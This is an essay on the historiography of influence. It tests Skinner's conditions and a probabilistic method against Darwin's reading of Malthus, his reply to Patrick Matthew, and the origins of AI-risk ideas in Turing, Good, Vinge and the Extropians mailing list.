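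Bevir (2000), in *The Role of Contexts in Understanding and Explanation*, gives a good reason not to conclude, as Skinner might, that the whole exercise began in the wrong place. He considers studying an author's context a useful rule of thumb, but denies that it is necessary or sufficient for understanding. Someone can correct a false expectation while reading, or start from a true one and still go wrong. Historians should therefore judge an interpretation by how well it fits the evidence, whatever method produced it. By that standard, the heading on Good's entry is fine and the one on Butler's is not, although Muehlhauser arrived at both in the same way.

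### What Turing was doing in 1951

Skinner thinks that to understand a statement, one has to know both what the words mean and what the author was doing in using them, such as warning, promising or joking. The philosopher J. L. Austin called what the author was doing the statement's illocutionary force. Bevir illustrates the difference with Daniel Defoe's *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters*, a pamphlet whose words recommend hanging religious dissenters but which was a parody aimed at people who opposed toleration.

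Muehlhauser's 1951 entry quotes Turing as writing that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". It is not clear whether Turing was warning anybody. The words come from a lecture he gave in Manchester and did not publish. In Muehlhauser's quotation, the first ellipsis replaces a remark that the machines would not die and could talk to each other "to sharpen their wits". The second replaces the end of the sentence, where Turing says that they would take control in the way Butler describes in *Erewhon*.

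These omissions leave out most of the evidence for a playful reading. Oxford University Press's *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* presents Turing as a satirist who made fun of both sides in a public argument. Newspapers of the late 1940s were predicting that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control", and the press found a pilot version of Turing's computer "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb". Others expected electronic brains to solve philosophical problems. Turing told reporters that a machine's sonnet would be better appreciated by another machine. On this reading, he was signaling to his audience not to take the prophecy too seriously when he referred to *Erewhon*, a satire, and when he commented that a similar humiliation threatens us from the pig or the rat.

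However, the article conflates two texts. *Erewhon* appears in the Manchester lecture, while the pig and the rat come from a BBC radio talk of the same year. In that talk, Turing said that people no longer worry about being overtaken by pigs, but that the new danger from machines is much closer and "is certainly something which can give us anxiety". He is unlikely to have added this if he only wanted to mock the alarmists.

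The passage is also difficult to read as a warning, because Turing recommends nothing in the lecture. People who give warnings usually want their audience to do something, as Wiener did. Turing asks his audience to assume "for the sake of argument" that thinking machines are possible, and then considers what would follow. The first consequence he gives is opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, and machines taking control comes soon after. The passage reads most naturally as a calm and slightly mischievous challenge to people who thought the human mind would always be superior. He probably believed the conclusion and enjoyed how much it would annoy them.

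So it is fair to report that Turing expected machines to take control eventually, but the lecture doesn't support the claim that he warned of it. On either reading, we can still examine his argument on its merits. Skinner denied that past authors can contribute to our debates, but Lamb replies that some of them deliberately made their arguments abstract enough to apply beyond their original occasion. Turing's reasoning about machines that learn, never die and improve one another's wits seems to be of that kind.

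### Skinner's conditions for influence

In the same essay, Skinner asks what a historian must show to explain a doctrine in a later writer, B, by the influence of an earlier writer, A. He worries that a historian who is merely reminded of one argument by another will report that association as a fact about B. The conditions he proposed in 1969 differ slightly from those in the 2002 version.

| | 1969 | 2002 |
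|---|---|---|
| Connection | The doctrines of A and B are genuinely similar | Historians know that B studied A's works |
| Other sources | B could not have found the doctrine in any writer except A | The same |
| Independence | The probability that the similarity is random is very low | B could not have arrived at the doctrine independently |

Skinner's 2002 revision requires evidence of reading instead of similarity, which is an improvement because influence can occur without similarity, as it did between Hebb and Good. The revised independence condition is less welcome, because it requires coincidence to be impossible, when in 1969 it only had to be improbable.

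Skinner applied the conditions to some standard claims in the history of political thought, including the claim that Thomas Hobbes influenced John Locke. He rejected that claim because Locke never explicitly discusses Hobbes and could have found the doctrines in question in many political writings of the 1650s. Skinner adds that Locke is known to have read some of those writings, whereas it is unclear how closely he read Hobbes.

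The obvious objection is that almost no claim of influence could pass Skinner's test. Skinner concedes that the condition on independence would be very hard to satisfy. The condition on other sources is not much easier, because a historian would have to show that the idea appeared in no other book, letter or conversation within B's reach. Claims about widely discussed ideas will therefore always fail, even though those are the ideas people most often pick up from one another.

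Skinner's memories of his own career show how much his conditions exclude. He had called the tracing of influences a "non-subject" in 1967, but he traces his own in a 2002 interview, Koikkalainen and Syrjämäki's *On Encountering the Past*. He recalls feeling sure as a young man that historians could find a context for any work of political philosophy. He is "not sure where that confidence came from", but suspects that he owed much of it to reading the philosopher R. G. Collingwood. If it had a source in more recent history-writing, he thinks, it must have been a book by J. G. A. Pocock. This account is sensible and suitably uncertain, but it fails Skinner's conditions because each of the two authors is an alternative source to the other.

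The conditions also don't allow for partial influence, though Collingwood may have supplied half of the confidence and Pocock the other half. The 2002 version also rules out indirect influence, since B must have studied A's works. A researcher who learned about the intelligence explosion from Vinge's essay and never read Good would count as not influenced by Good, even though Vinge's essay reproduces Good's argument.

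The condition on other sources rests on a common idea about causes, that A influenced B only if B would not have had the thought without A. This works in simple cases but fails when B would otherwise have got the thought from another source. Suppose that a student reads about the intelligence explosion in Vinge on Monday, and that a friend was going to lend her Good's paper on Tuesday. Without Vinge she would have had the idea a day later, but she still got it from Vinge. Philosophers call this pre-emption, where one cause produces an effect before a backup cause can. In the same way, if Locke did take a doctrine from Hobbes, then Hobbes influenced him even if the pamphlets of the 1650s contained the same doctrine, though the pamphlets would make the influence harder to prove.

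A better test is whether B met the idea in A's work, and whether that affected when B had the thought, how B put it, or how seriously B took it. Without Vinge, the student would not have had the idea on Monday, or in Vinge's words. A historian can sometimes answer questions this specific from letters and reading notes, but no document could show what somebody would have thought in a world without Hobbes.

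Even a proven influence is an incomplete explanation. Anyone who writes about politics or machines has read hundreds of books, most of which had no visible effect on their work. A historian who shows that an idea came from one of those books still has to explain why the writer adopted that idea rather than others they had read.

Skinner came to regret the manner of the 1969 essay. He told Koikkalainen and Syrjämäki that he had written it in "frustrated rage" as a "terrorist attack" on the historians of the day, and that much of it now struck him as "philosophically ill-judged as well as abusive". He cut it to half its length for republication. But the revised version kept conditions for influence and made one of them stricter, so his regret did not extend to his suspicion of influence. Some historians of political thought have since argued that claims of influence are worth examining. *Meaning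 and understanding in the history of ideas and beyond* (Blau, 2026) collects thirteen chapters on the essay and its methods, two of them about computer analysis of texts, and ends with a rejoinder by Skinner.

### Four explanations of a resemblance

Skinner's conditions are much more useful as questions than as a pass mark. Each of them points to some other way in which A and B could have come to resemble each other. With those written out, there are four hypotheses to compare:

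1. Direct influence: B took the idea from A's work.
2. A transmission chain: B took it from other people or texts, which had it from A.
3. A common source: A and B both took it from something older.
4. Independence: B worked it out without help from A or from anything that A had used.

Skinner asks the historian to eliminate every explanation except direct influence. It is more realistic to ask how well each explanation predicts the evidence. For example, if Bostrom took the treacherous turn directly from Ryan's novel, we might hope to find the novel in his notes, or some peculiar detail of its plot in his examples. If the idea reached him through intermediaries, there should be traces of them, such as an essay or a mailing-list post that discussed the novel. If Ryan and Bostrom both drew on an older story, their versions should share what was in that story and little else. If Bostrom reasoned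 his way to the idea, the versions should share only what the logic requires, namely that a weak agent with hostile aims has a reason to hide them.

Chains of influence are especially hard to test in this field. Muehlhauser notes that people on the extropians mailing list, which began in 1991, first proposed many ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. He says the subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private. A lack of published evidence for a chain is therefore weak evidence that none existed.

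The hypotheses can also be true together. Someone may hear an idea from a friend, read it in A a year later and then improve it alone. It helps to trace each feature of the idea separately, since the general thesis may have come through intermediaries while a particular example came directly from A.

### A worked example

Probability theory provides a way to combine the evidence. Start with the odds of direct influence before looking at any of it. Then, for each piece of evidence, ask how much more likely it would be if there had been direct influence than if there had not. That ratio is the factor by which to multiply the odds:

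new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence given direct influence ÷ probability of the evidence otherwise)

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Nobody has measured them. Suppose the odds of direct influence start at 1 to 4.

| Evidence | Factor | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.25 | 20% |
| A and B share a general thesis | 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Proof that B had access to A's work | 3 | 1.5 | 60% |
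| B is silent about A where one would expect a citation | 0.3 | 0.45 | 31% |
| A and B share a rare phrase | 20 | 9 | 90% |

The shared thesis is weak evidence, because people who never read A might well hold it too. Access is somewhat stronger evidence, but B had access to thousands of works that made no difference. The factor of 0.3 for silence would be right if an author influenced by A would stay silent about it three times in ten, and an author not influenced by A would always be silent. Together these three pieces of evidence raise the probability of influence only from 20% to 31%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the shared phrase, since two people seldom choose the same unusual wording by accident.

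The 90% may overstate the case for direct influence, because the calculation groups the other three hypotheses as "otherwise", and one of them, a transmission chain, could also have carried the phrase from A to B. Suppose that, before anyone notices the phrase, half of the probability against direct influence belongs to a transmission chain, and that a chain is half as likely as direct reading to deliver the phrase intact. Then the phrase is at least a quarter as likely without direct influence as with it, so its factor is at most 4. The odds rise from 0.45 to at most 1.8, which is a probability of 64%. The phrase is still excellent evidence that something connects A to B, but it is weaker evidence that B read A.

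Multiplying the factors also assumes that each one adds new information, which is often false. If the proof of access is a notebook in which B copied out the rare phrase, then access and phrase are largely one piece of evidence, and multiplying them counts it twice. Two authors who share a thesis may share its technical vocabulary for that reason alone, so a shared phrase is less surprising than it looks. Membership of the same small circle could explain the thesis, the access and the phrase together. B's silence about A also matters much more if B cites A on every other subject than if B never cites anyone. The remedy is to estimate each factor on the assumption that the earlier evidence is already known. This is harder than multiplying four numbers, and historians will disagree about the results, but they can see which estimate they disagree about.

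### What an earlier work can influence

The calculation still doesn't specify what A is supposed to have influenced. An earlier work can affect a later idea in at least four ways, and a historian with evidence for one may be tempted to claim another.

An earlier text can give an author an idea, as when someone first meets the intelligence explosion in Vinge's essay. It can also shape the form, meaning the wording, examples or order of the argument, even if the author already had the idea. Vinge reproduced Good's passage in his 1993 essay, so Good certainly affected its form.

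Third, the earlier work may affect the author's confidence. A researcher who has worried privately about machines taking over, and then learns that Turing expected it, may be more willing to publish. This kind of influence is easy to miss because the researcher might have written the same text without knowing Turing's view. Only letters, drafts or recollections are likely to reveal it.

Finally, an earlier work can change how seriously other people take an idea. Russell and Tegmark used Turing and Wiener in this way when they answered the charge of Luddism.

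A work can be the origin of an idea only if the author encountered it, directly or through others, before having the idea, but it can lend the idea public standing many decades later. Muehlhauser's timeline belongs to this later stage. He learned no new ideas from compiling it, but a commenter on the post suggested that it could signal to casual readers that people had been publishing on the subject for many decades.

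## Evidence of reading, access and personal contact

An earlier work can influence a later author directly only if that author comes across it. The best evidence that this happened is a dated note in which the author responds to the work. The weakest is that the work was in print and the author could have read it. Claims about the history of AI risk ideas often rely on the weakest evidence.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
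|---|---|---|
| Dated note on the work | The author had read some of it by then and reacted to it | Whether the reaction lasted |
| Letter discussing the work | The author knew of it by then | Whether they had read it or only heard about it |
| Marginalia (notes in the margins of a book) | The author paid attention to those pages | When, unless the notes have dates |
| Entry in a reading list | The author says they read it | How carefully, and what they took from it |
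| Loan record, or a copy the author owned | The author had the book in hand | Whether they opened it |
| Shared workplace | The two people could talk | What they talked about |
| Availability in print | Reading it was possible | Whether the author ever saw it |

The order is only a rough guide. A shared workplace is poor evidence that someone read a particular book, but it may be the best evidence for ideas that nobody had published. Historians have nearly every kind of evidence in the table for Darwin. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) lists his marginalia, the references in his publications, his borrowing records from two libraries, and sale catalogues of books that had belonged to older relatives.

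Proof that someone read a book is still only weak evidence that it influenced them, because people read so much. Darwin averaged one book every ten days for 23 years, which is about 840 books. If we assume, generously, that twenty of them changed his theory of species in some important way, then a book has about a 2% chance of being one of the twenty when all we know is that he read it.

Evidence of reading is much more useful for refuting claims of influence than for supporting them, because an idea that an author wrote down in March cannot have come from a book they first opened in June. The date of the reading can therefore matter more than the fact that it happened.

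### Darwin reads Malthus

Darwin credited Thomas Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population* with helping him find natural selection. Malthus argued that population tends to outgrow the food supply, so famine and other checks must hold it down. Darwin kept two kinds of notebook that give different dates for when he read the essay.

One sort of notebook listed books. In the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Darwin's reading notebooks*, Malthus appears under 3 October 1838, just below a work on physiognomy, the art of judging character from faces. A reader could not tell from the list that one of the two was about to change biology. The other sort held Darwin's thoughts about how species change. There he was already reacting to Malthus on 28 September, when he wrote that "there is a force like a hundred thousand wedges" pushing well-adapted forms into the gaps in nature and thrusting out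 weaker ones. The October date may be when he finished the book.

The pages containing the September entry were missing from the notebook until 1967. *Darwin, Malthus, and Selection* (Herbert, 1971) describes how their absence misled Gavin de Beer, who edited the notebooks. He guessed that Darwin had read Malthus only after filling this one, so he quoted a remark in it about slightly favoured forms "getting the upper hand" as evidence that Darwin had reached natural selection without Malthus. Herbert thinks Darwin wrote the remark after reading Malthus. If so, de Beer mistook a likely effect of Malthus's book for evidence that Darwin had reached the idea without it.

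Marginalia could have misled historians too. Darwin wrote "April 1841" inside his own copy of Malthus, so his notes in its margins cannot record his first response. He had owned works by the explorer Alexander von Humboldt since the early 1830s, and these cite Malthus and compare birth and death rates among different peoples. Darwin marked other passages in Humboldt's works but not those. He therefore had access to some of Malthus's ideas for years, but apparently took little interest in them.

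Herbert argues that Darwin already had a different picture of the struggle for existence, from the geologist Charles Lyell. Lyell wrote mostly about competition between species and assumed that most species produce about as many young as they need to maintain their numbers. Malthus showed how many individuals of a single species must die, which led Darwin to apply the struggle to individuals, whose differences he had been studying for some time. Herbert concludes that Malthus was a "contributor rather than catalyst", because his book supplied part of the theory instead of just triggering an idea Darwin was about to have anyway.

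The dated note makes it nearly certain that Malthus influenced Darwin, but historians who could agree on when Darwin read Malthus still disagree about what Malthus contributed. An article in The New York Review of Books argues that the notebooks show a "creeping conviction" rather than a sudden triumph. *Revolutions in the Head* discusses the historian Robert Young, who placed Malthus and Darwin in a "common context" of biological and social theory. Meiring argues that Young's account and others like it have overlooked Malthus's role in Darwin's moral theory, and that Darwin read him as a "great" moralist, not as a political economist.

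A book's absence from Darwin's list is also weak evidence that he did not read it. The list's editors warn that it is far from complete. In his copy of a Royal Society catalogue, Darwin wrote "read" beside quite a few works he never entered in the notebooks. Darwin Online's *The Complete Library of Charles Darwin* reconstructs 7,550 titles and reports that scholars previously knew of only 15% of the library. Failing to find a book in that 15% would have been very little evidence that Darwin didn't have it.

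Darwin's reading lists sometimes show more than which books he read. He wanted to see two works that he noted were "quoted by Malthus", so he was following up Malthus's references. He also told himself to read Aristotle "to see whether any of my views are ancient", so he was looking for his own precursors and evidently already held those views.

### Measuring Darwin's reading

Murdock, Allen and DeDeo (2015), in *Exploration and Exploitation of Victorian Science in Darwin's Reading Notebooks*, made the first quantitative study of the lists. They located the full text of 665 of the 687 English non-fiction works that Darwin mentioned. They then used a topic model, a statistical method that represents each book as a mixture of subjects on the basis of the words in it. For each book, they calculated how surprising its mixture would be to a reader who expected more of what came before:

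surprise = Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of topic i in the earlier reading, and qᵢ is its share in the new book. Suppose the earlier reading was half geology and half travel. A new book with the same balance has a surprise of zero. One that is 90% geology and 10% travel has a surprise of 0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2), or about 0.53 bits.

The average surprise from one book to the next was 10.78 bits. Shuffling the list 1,000 times, without ever placing a book before its publication, gave an average of 11.41 bits. Darwin therefore tended to follow a book with a related one. A statistical model with no information about his life placed a shift towards more varied reading at 16 September 1854. Darwin's journal shows that he had begun sorting his notes on species a week earlier.

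This is good evidence about when Darwin's interests changed, but the study measures which books he chose, not what he learned from them. Murdock, Allen and DeDeo (2018) come closer to measuring influence in *The Development of Darwin's Origin of Species*, which compares his reading with his writing. They found that the *Origin* was less surprising given his reading up to 1859 than his private essay of 1842 was given his reading up to 1842. They take this as support for the view that what he read between 1842 and 1859 was relevant to the book.

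But they also found that, on any given date, the *Origin* was more surprising than the 1842 essay. Together, the two results imply that the essay became less surprising between 1842 and 1859 as Darwin's reading moved towards it, although its text stayed the same. This may have happened because a longer reading list covers more subjects, or because Darwin was choosing books relevant to a theory he already held, in which case his writing influenced his reading.

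In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent Darwin an essay on natural selection, which he had worked out independently. The researchers also compared this essay's mixture of topics with Darwin's and found it closer to Darwin's private essays of 1842 and 1844, which Wallace had never seen, than to the *Origin*. A computer can detect that two authors wrote about similar subjects, but historians still need letters, notes and dates to find out whether either had read the other.

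### Who could have read Turing's 1951 lecture?

Histories of AI risk now routinely quote Turing's prediction that machines would take control, but for a long time few people could have known of it. The prediction comes from his talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). According to an editor's introduction, Turing gave the talk on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC Home Service produced in Manchester. Each week a guest spoke and a panel responded. The regular panellists included the mathematicians Max Newman and Peter Hilton, who had both worked with Turing during the war, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi.

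These three are the most likely to have heard the talk in person, though a list of regulars doesn't show who attended. Newman and Hilton were Turing's colleagues at Manchester and could have learned his opinions in conversation. A radio audience might have been much larger, but there is seldom any record of who listened, and listeners could not look up the wording afterwards.

This talk is easily confused with Turing's *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), a separate lecture in a series on calculating machines. That lecture contains the remark about the pig and the rat. The BBC broadcast it on 15 May and repeated it on 3 July. According to his mother, Turing avoided the first broadcast but found the courage to listen to the repeat. Someone who later remembered hearing Turing on the radio in 1951 is at least as likely to have heard this series as the Manchester programme.

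The Manchester lecture seems to have first appeared in print in 1959, in a biography of Turing by his mother, Sara. The journal *Philosophia Mathematica* published it in 1996, and Jack Copeland included it in his collection *The Essential Turing* in 2004, after which anyone interested in Turing could find it easily.

*Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951) also existed in typescript. King's College, Cambridge, holds two versions in one envelope, one with pages numbered 1–10 and the other 96–101. The second set of numbers suggests that someone typed that version as part of a longer document, perhaps the biography. The college has a further typescript of the paper, which archivists left out of their 1977 and 1985 catalogues of Turing's papers.

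Before the 1990s, the only people who could have known the lecture were those who heard it, anyone Turing showed a copy, readers of Sara Turing's book, and visitors to the archive. An American writer in 1990 could have found the biography in a good library, but would have needed some reason to look there for a prediction about machines. Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think was far easier to obtain, but it does not predict that they will take control. Anyone who claims that the lecture's prediction shaped the AI risk ideas of the 1980s or early 1990s therefore needs evidence that a particular person had read it. Influence after 2004 is much more plausible, but many of the arguments already existed by then.

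### Turing and Good

I. J. Good did not need the printed lecture to learn what Turing thought, because he joined Turing's codebreaking team at Bletchley Park in 1941. Good later recalled that they had discussed how a machine might play chess, so both men were taking machine intelligence seriously more than twenty years before Good's 1965 paper on the ultraintelligent machine.

Turing certainly influenced Good's statistics, since the two were in close contact and Good credited him with the ideas behind two distinctive techniques. In the first, Turing weighed evidence with the same odds calculation that historians can use to weigh claims of influence, but took logarithms so that codebreakers could add the factors instead of multiplying them. Good built much of his later work on this approach. The second, now called Good–Turing estimation, is a method for estimating how common unseen species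 or words are.

Turing and Good knew each other, but the other evidence needed to show that Turing influenced Good's idea of an intelligence explosion is missing. Two people could discuss chess-playing machines at length without reaching Good's argument about machines that design better machines. The timing also gives little support. Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would take control, after his wartime work with Good had ended. Good had left Manchester University in 1948, the year Turing arrived. Turing may well have said something similar to Good earlier, or in a letter, but that is a guess.

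Good had written down the core of his argument by 1959, the year the lecture appeared in print in Sara Turing's biography, so he is unlikely to have got it from the printed version. If he got the idea from Turing, it was probably in conversation. Given wartime secrecy, it is unsurprising that the two left no detailed record of their talk at Bletchley, so its absence counts only slightly against influence.

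On this evidence, long contact with Turing, who thought people could build thinking machines, probably strengthened Good's interest in them and his confidence that people could build them. The evidence does not show that Turing gave Good the idea of machines designing ever better machines.

### The missing years of the Extropians list

Conversations about AI risk from the 1990s should be easier to trace, because many took place by email, which records the sender and date. From 1991, one of the most important forums was the Extropians list, whose members hoped to overcome human limits, including death, through technology.

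The first five years of the list are missing from the public archive, and subscribers disagreed about whether anyone had kept them. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, explained that subscribers had needed an author's permission to forward a post to anyone else. He thought a public archive would require consent from "a ton of people", and that anything valuable on the old list was "essentially lost". The next day Max More (1996), president of the Extropy Institute, which ran the list, wrote that there was "no archive for the first five years". Eight days later, More wrote that he had almost all the postings, mostly on floppy disks. The economist Robin Hanson said he also had many megabytes of them, and Hal Finney (1996), a member since August 1991, said he had been reading some of the very old posts that day.

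The confusion returned in 1999, when another member said that the early days "were not archived". Yudkowsky (1999) replied, largely in capitals, that people treat the burning of the Library of Alexandria as a tragedy while this was going on in their own backyard. More (1999) told him to relax, saying that he himself had practically all of the early material and believed at least two other people did too.

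These statements mostly agree if "no archive" meant no public archive. In *The Extropian Principles* (1996), More announced on 25 July 1996 that the list had moved to a new server and that posts were now being archived. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser wrote that the private period ended in 1998, but a commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that the public files included posts from 1996 and 1997. Muehlhauser replied that he had probably got the year wrong. More said the list had been private partly so that people could speak without their views getting back to their employers.

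The number of missing messages is hard to estimate. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* puts the main public archive at about 130,000 messages over roughly eight years, or about 16,000 a year. If the list was only a quarter as busy before July 1996, subscribers wrote about 20,000 messages that historians cannot read. These would cover the period when Vinge published his 1993 essay on the singularity.

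The gap in the archive can make ideas look newer than they are. *A double feature on the extropians* describes constant surprise at how much of the modern discussion of AI and existential risk "had already been covered in 1996". The archive starts in that same year, and the subscribers are unlikely to have thought of all this within a few months. They had probably been discussing some of it for years. A founder of the Extropy Institute, commenting on Roots of Progress, says that from the early 1990s the list covered many ideas now considered prophetic. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he is probably right about at least some of them.

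Printed work from the same years has survived much better than list messages, which turn up mainly by luck. Deku-shrub, a LessWrong user, has pieced together most issues of the movement's magazine, *Extropy*, from 1988 to 1996. A set of list statistics from 1994 still exists because Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, forwarded it to a different mailing list. If one person had published an idea about AI in a magazine in 1992 and another had emailed the same idea to the Extropians, only the magazine writer would appear in a timeline today, even if everyone who later developed the idea got it from the email.

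The missing messages can also make later authors look more independent than they were. Two people who never cite each other may both have picked up an argument on the list, or from friends who were on it. Without the messages, a historian would probably credit them with separate discoveries, or assume both had read the same book.

In the 1999 exchange, Yudkowsky wrote that he had somehow got the impression that the list was launched in 1996, so he had presumably not read its first five years of discussion. If that discussion influenced his early thinking about AI, it was probably through people who had been on the list then and repeated the arguments later.

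Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom seems to have published a dated reading list like Darwin's. Mailing lists can partly make up for this, because subscribers write about what they are reading. Finney recalled that his first post, in 1991, was about the book *The Big Bang Never Happened*. For that book, the post is nearly as good as an entry in a reading notebook. A similar post by Yudkowsky about Good or Vinge would prove that he knew of their work by that date, but he might have read it years earlier.

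## Acknowledgments and later recollections

Reading lists and letters can show that an author came across an idea, but they seldom show what the author then did with it. Only the author could observe that, so an author's own statement is the most direct evidence of influence historians can get. It is often unreliable, because authors have motives for what they say about their sources and because they forget.

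Some acknowledgments are courtesies to supervisors, hosts and friends who contributed no ideas. Others come from a wish for respectable intellectual ancestors, since someone with a strange theory about machines can gain a lot by mentioning von Neumann. Authors who want to look original tend to understate their debts instead, so historians can't simply discount every acknowledgment by the same amount. Later recollections can also be unreliable, because a well-known author who has often explained where an idea came from may now remember the explanation rather than the events.

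The most awkward possibility is cryptomnesia, which means mistaking a remembered idea for one's own. A researcher might hear an argument over dinner, forget the conversation, and two years later think of the argument as if it were new. She would honestly deny having got it from anybody, so a sincere denial doesn't rule out influence. But cryptomnesia is also far too easy to allege, since the accused can't disprove it. A historian who suggests it should have positive evidence, such as proof that the author once had a copy of the source.

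Four questions help to sort good acknowledgments from bad ones:

1. Did the author make it at the time, or years later? A remark from the same month is worth more than an interview thirty years on.
2. Does it name a particular idea, or only a person? "I owe a great deal to Wiener" could refer to a theory, a job or a kind word.
3. Does it go against the author's interest? People seldom give away credit that they could have kept.
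4. Does other evidence agree? It has to be independent of the acknowledgment. The same author telling the same story again doesn't count for much.

### Darwin's reply to Matthew

Patrick Matthew, a Scottish fruit grower, published a book in 1831 on growing timber for warships. It contained a few passages on what Darwin later called natural selection. Less than five months after *On the Origin of Species* came out, Matthew claimed that he had described the idea before Darwin, in *Nature's law of selection*, a letter in the *Gardeners' Chronicle* of 7 April 1860.

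Darwin wrote his reply, *To Gardeners' Chronicle*, within a week. He freely acknowledged that Matthew had "anticipated by many years" his explanation of the origin of species. He apologised for his "entire ignorance" of the book, and thought nobody would be surprised that he had not heard of views stated so briefly in the appendix to a work on naval timber. He promised a notice in the next edition of the *Origin*.

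This short letter contains two statements that deserve different amounts of trust. The first, which grants Matthew priority, does well on all four questions. Darwin made it promptly, named the exact idea, and gave up his claim to have been first with the most important theory of his life. His private letters agree with it. He wrote to the geologist Charles Lyell that Matthew "briefly but completely anticipates" the theory, in a letter quoted by OpenMind, a popular-science site. Darwin even chose not to press a fair objection. He told the botanist Joseph Hooker that the case looked a little stronger in the newspaper than in the book, where the passages are scattered in three places, but that pointing this out would be "mere hair-splitting". In the promised notice, published in 1861 and reproduced by Darwin Online, Darwin mentions some differences between the two theories, calls them unimportant,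 and grants that Matthew "clearly saw" the full force of natural selection.

The second statement, Darwin's denial, served his own interest. He would have written it whether he had never seen the book, had stolen from it, or had read it in the 1830s and forgotten it, so the sentence alone barely helps to choose between these explanations. The surrounding evidence helps much more. Darwin told Lyell that he had ordered the book, as someone would naturally do on first hearing of it. A plagiarist might have said this as a cover story, but he would have had to deceive a close friend in private as well as the readers of a gardening paper. Darwin's notebooks also show him working towards the theory in dated steps, with Malthus supplying a large part of it, which leaves less for Matthew's influence to explain.

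Matthew himself believed Darwin. In his rejoinder, headed *The Origin of Species*, he wrote that he had "not the least doubt" that Darwin had thought himself the first discoverer. Matthew had more reason than anyone to be suspicious, so his statement is some evidence that Darwin was sincere. But Darwin could have sincerely believed this even if he had come across Matthew's idea earlier and forgotten the source (cryptomnesia).

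Matthew did correct Darwin on one point. Darwin had written that apparently no other naturalist had heard of Matthew's views, and Matthew replied that this was wrong, referring to an occasion some fifteen years earlier. Matthew was an interested party relying on an old memory, but Darwin's evidence was no better, because he couldn't know what every other naturalist had read. If even one naturalist knew the book, the idea could have reached Darwin in conversation, and he could still have truthfully said that he had never heard of Matthew.

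People still dispute Darwin's denial. *Plagiarising Science Fraud* (2015), a post on a blog that campaigns on Matthew's behalf, argues that Darwin's name for the theory and some of his examples are too close to Matthew's for coincidence. Shared wording can be good evidence of copying, but here it has to outweigh the notebooks and the private letters. Darwin very probably had not read Matthew. Those records are the best evidence for this, and his denial adds rather little.

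### Turing names Butler

In his 1951 Manchester talk, Turing named Butler's *Erewhon* when he predicted that machines would take control, so the reference dates from the time and is tied to a particular idea. He was hardly trying to borrow authority, because citing a Victorian novelist would not make a mathematician's predictions more credible. But he only compared his prediction with Butler's story and did not say that he got it there. *Erewhon* could have been his source, an illustration that his audience would recognise, or a joke.

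It is hard to believe that Turing mentioned *Erewhon* only as a joke, though Oxford University Press prefers that reading because the book is a satire. His 1950 paper on whether machines can think lists "The Book of the Machines", the scholar's treatise in *Erewhon*, in its bibliography, where a purely comic reference would be out of place. Denis Williams, a friend from Cambridge, also recalled that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled".

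There is better evidence that Turing used Butler as an illustration. In June 1949 Turing told *The Times* that he saw no reason why a machine should not eventually compete with the human intellect in any field. Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, wrote to the paper in alarm, suggesting that people might have to guard themselves against hostile machines, as Butler's Erewhonians had. An opponent had therefore already used Butler against Turing two years before the 1951 talk, and Turing may have been cheerfully accepting the comparison.

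The case that *Erewhon* was a source for Turing's ideas depends mostly on his mother's account. In her 1959 biography, Sara Turing wrote that he read some fiction in his late teens and was particularly fond of *Erewhon*, which "possibly set him to think about the construction of an actual intelligent machine". The claim is specific, and she had no stake in Butler's reputation. But she made it nearly thirty years after he read the novel, and her biography includes the Manchester talk, so she had probably seen his reference to *Erewhon* before she wrote the sentence. Her "possibly" may be a guess based on that reference, in which case the biography adds little to the evidence from the talk. She could easily have remembered his fondness for the novel without the talk, though.

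Turing also had a more recent reason to think about Butler. In 1948 he met P. N. Furbank, who published a short study of Butler that year and became one of Turing's closest friends. In his 1948 report on intelligent machinery, Turing compared being overtaken by machines to being superseded by another animal species. This is close to Butler's picture, but the report did not mention Butler. Turing then named Butler in both 1950 and 1951. Conversations with Furbank would explain the change, though nobody seems to have recorded any on this subject.

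The evidence makes it nearly certain that Turing knew *Erewhon* long before the talk. The novel probably affected how he put his prediction, as a story about one kind of creature succeeding another, whatever Butler had meant by it. It is less likely to have given him his reasons, which were mostly about how machines would learn, a subject he had worked on for years. Only Turing could have said whether his teenage enthusiasm for *Erewhon* first made him wonder about intelligent machines, and he does not seem to have done so.

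### When did Vinge find Good and von Neumann?

Vinge's 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes Good's argument at length and quotes von Neumann by way of Ulam. These quotations prove only that Vinge knew both passages by March 1993, when he presented the essay at a NASA symposium, not that he got the idea from Good or the word from von Neumann. By then he had been using the word "singularity" for more than ten years.

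Vinge said several times that he first used the term "singularity" in 1982, on a panel at an AI conference at Carnegie Mellon University. In a 2012 *Wired* podcast interview, *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge*, he recalled that the term probably came to him while he was speaking. He was thinking of how little information black holes let out, much as a world run by superhuman minds would be unintelligible to people.

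That recollection came thirty years after the fact, but a much earlier document supports it. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints the passage from the January 1983 issue of *Omni* in which Vinge introduced the word to a general audience. He compared the coming transition to the "knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" and mentioned no earlier user of the word. The entry also quotes a 2001 interview in which he said that for the NASA essay he "also tried to look at precursors", and went straight on to Ulam's obituary of von Neumann. This suggests that he found Ulam's passage in 1992 or 1993, while looking for precursors.

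His incentives point the same way. In 2012 he said that superhuman AI had been implicit in other people's work since at least the 1950s, and that the term was the only thing he had said on the panel that made a special difference. Yet in 1993 he had volunteered that von Neumann used the term before him. This was easier to admit because he thought von Neumann had meant something else by it, but a man anxious about his originality would have left the quotation out.

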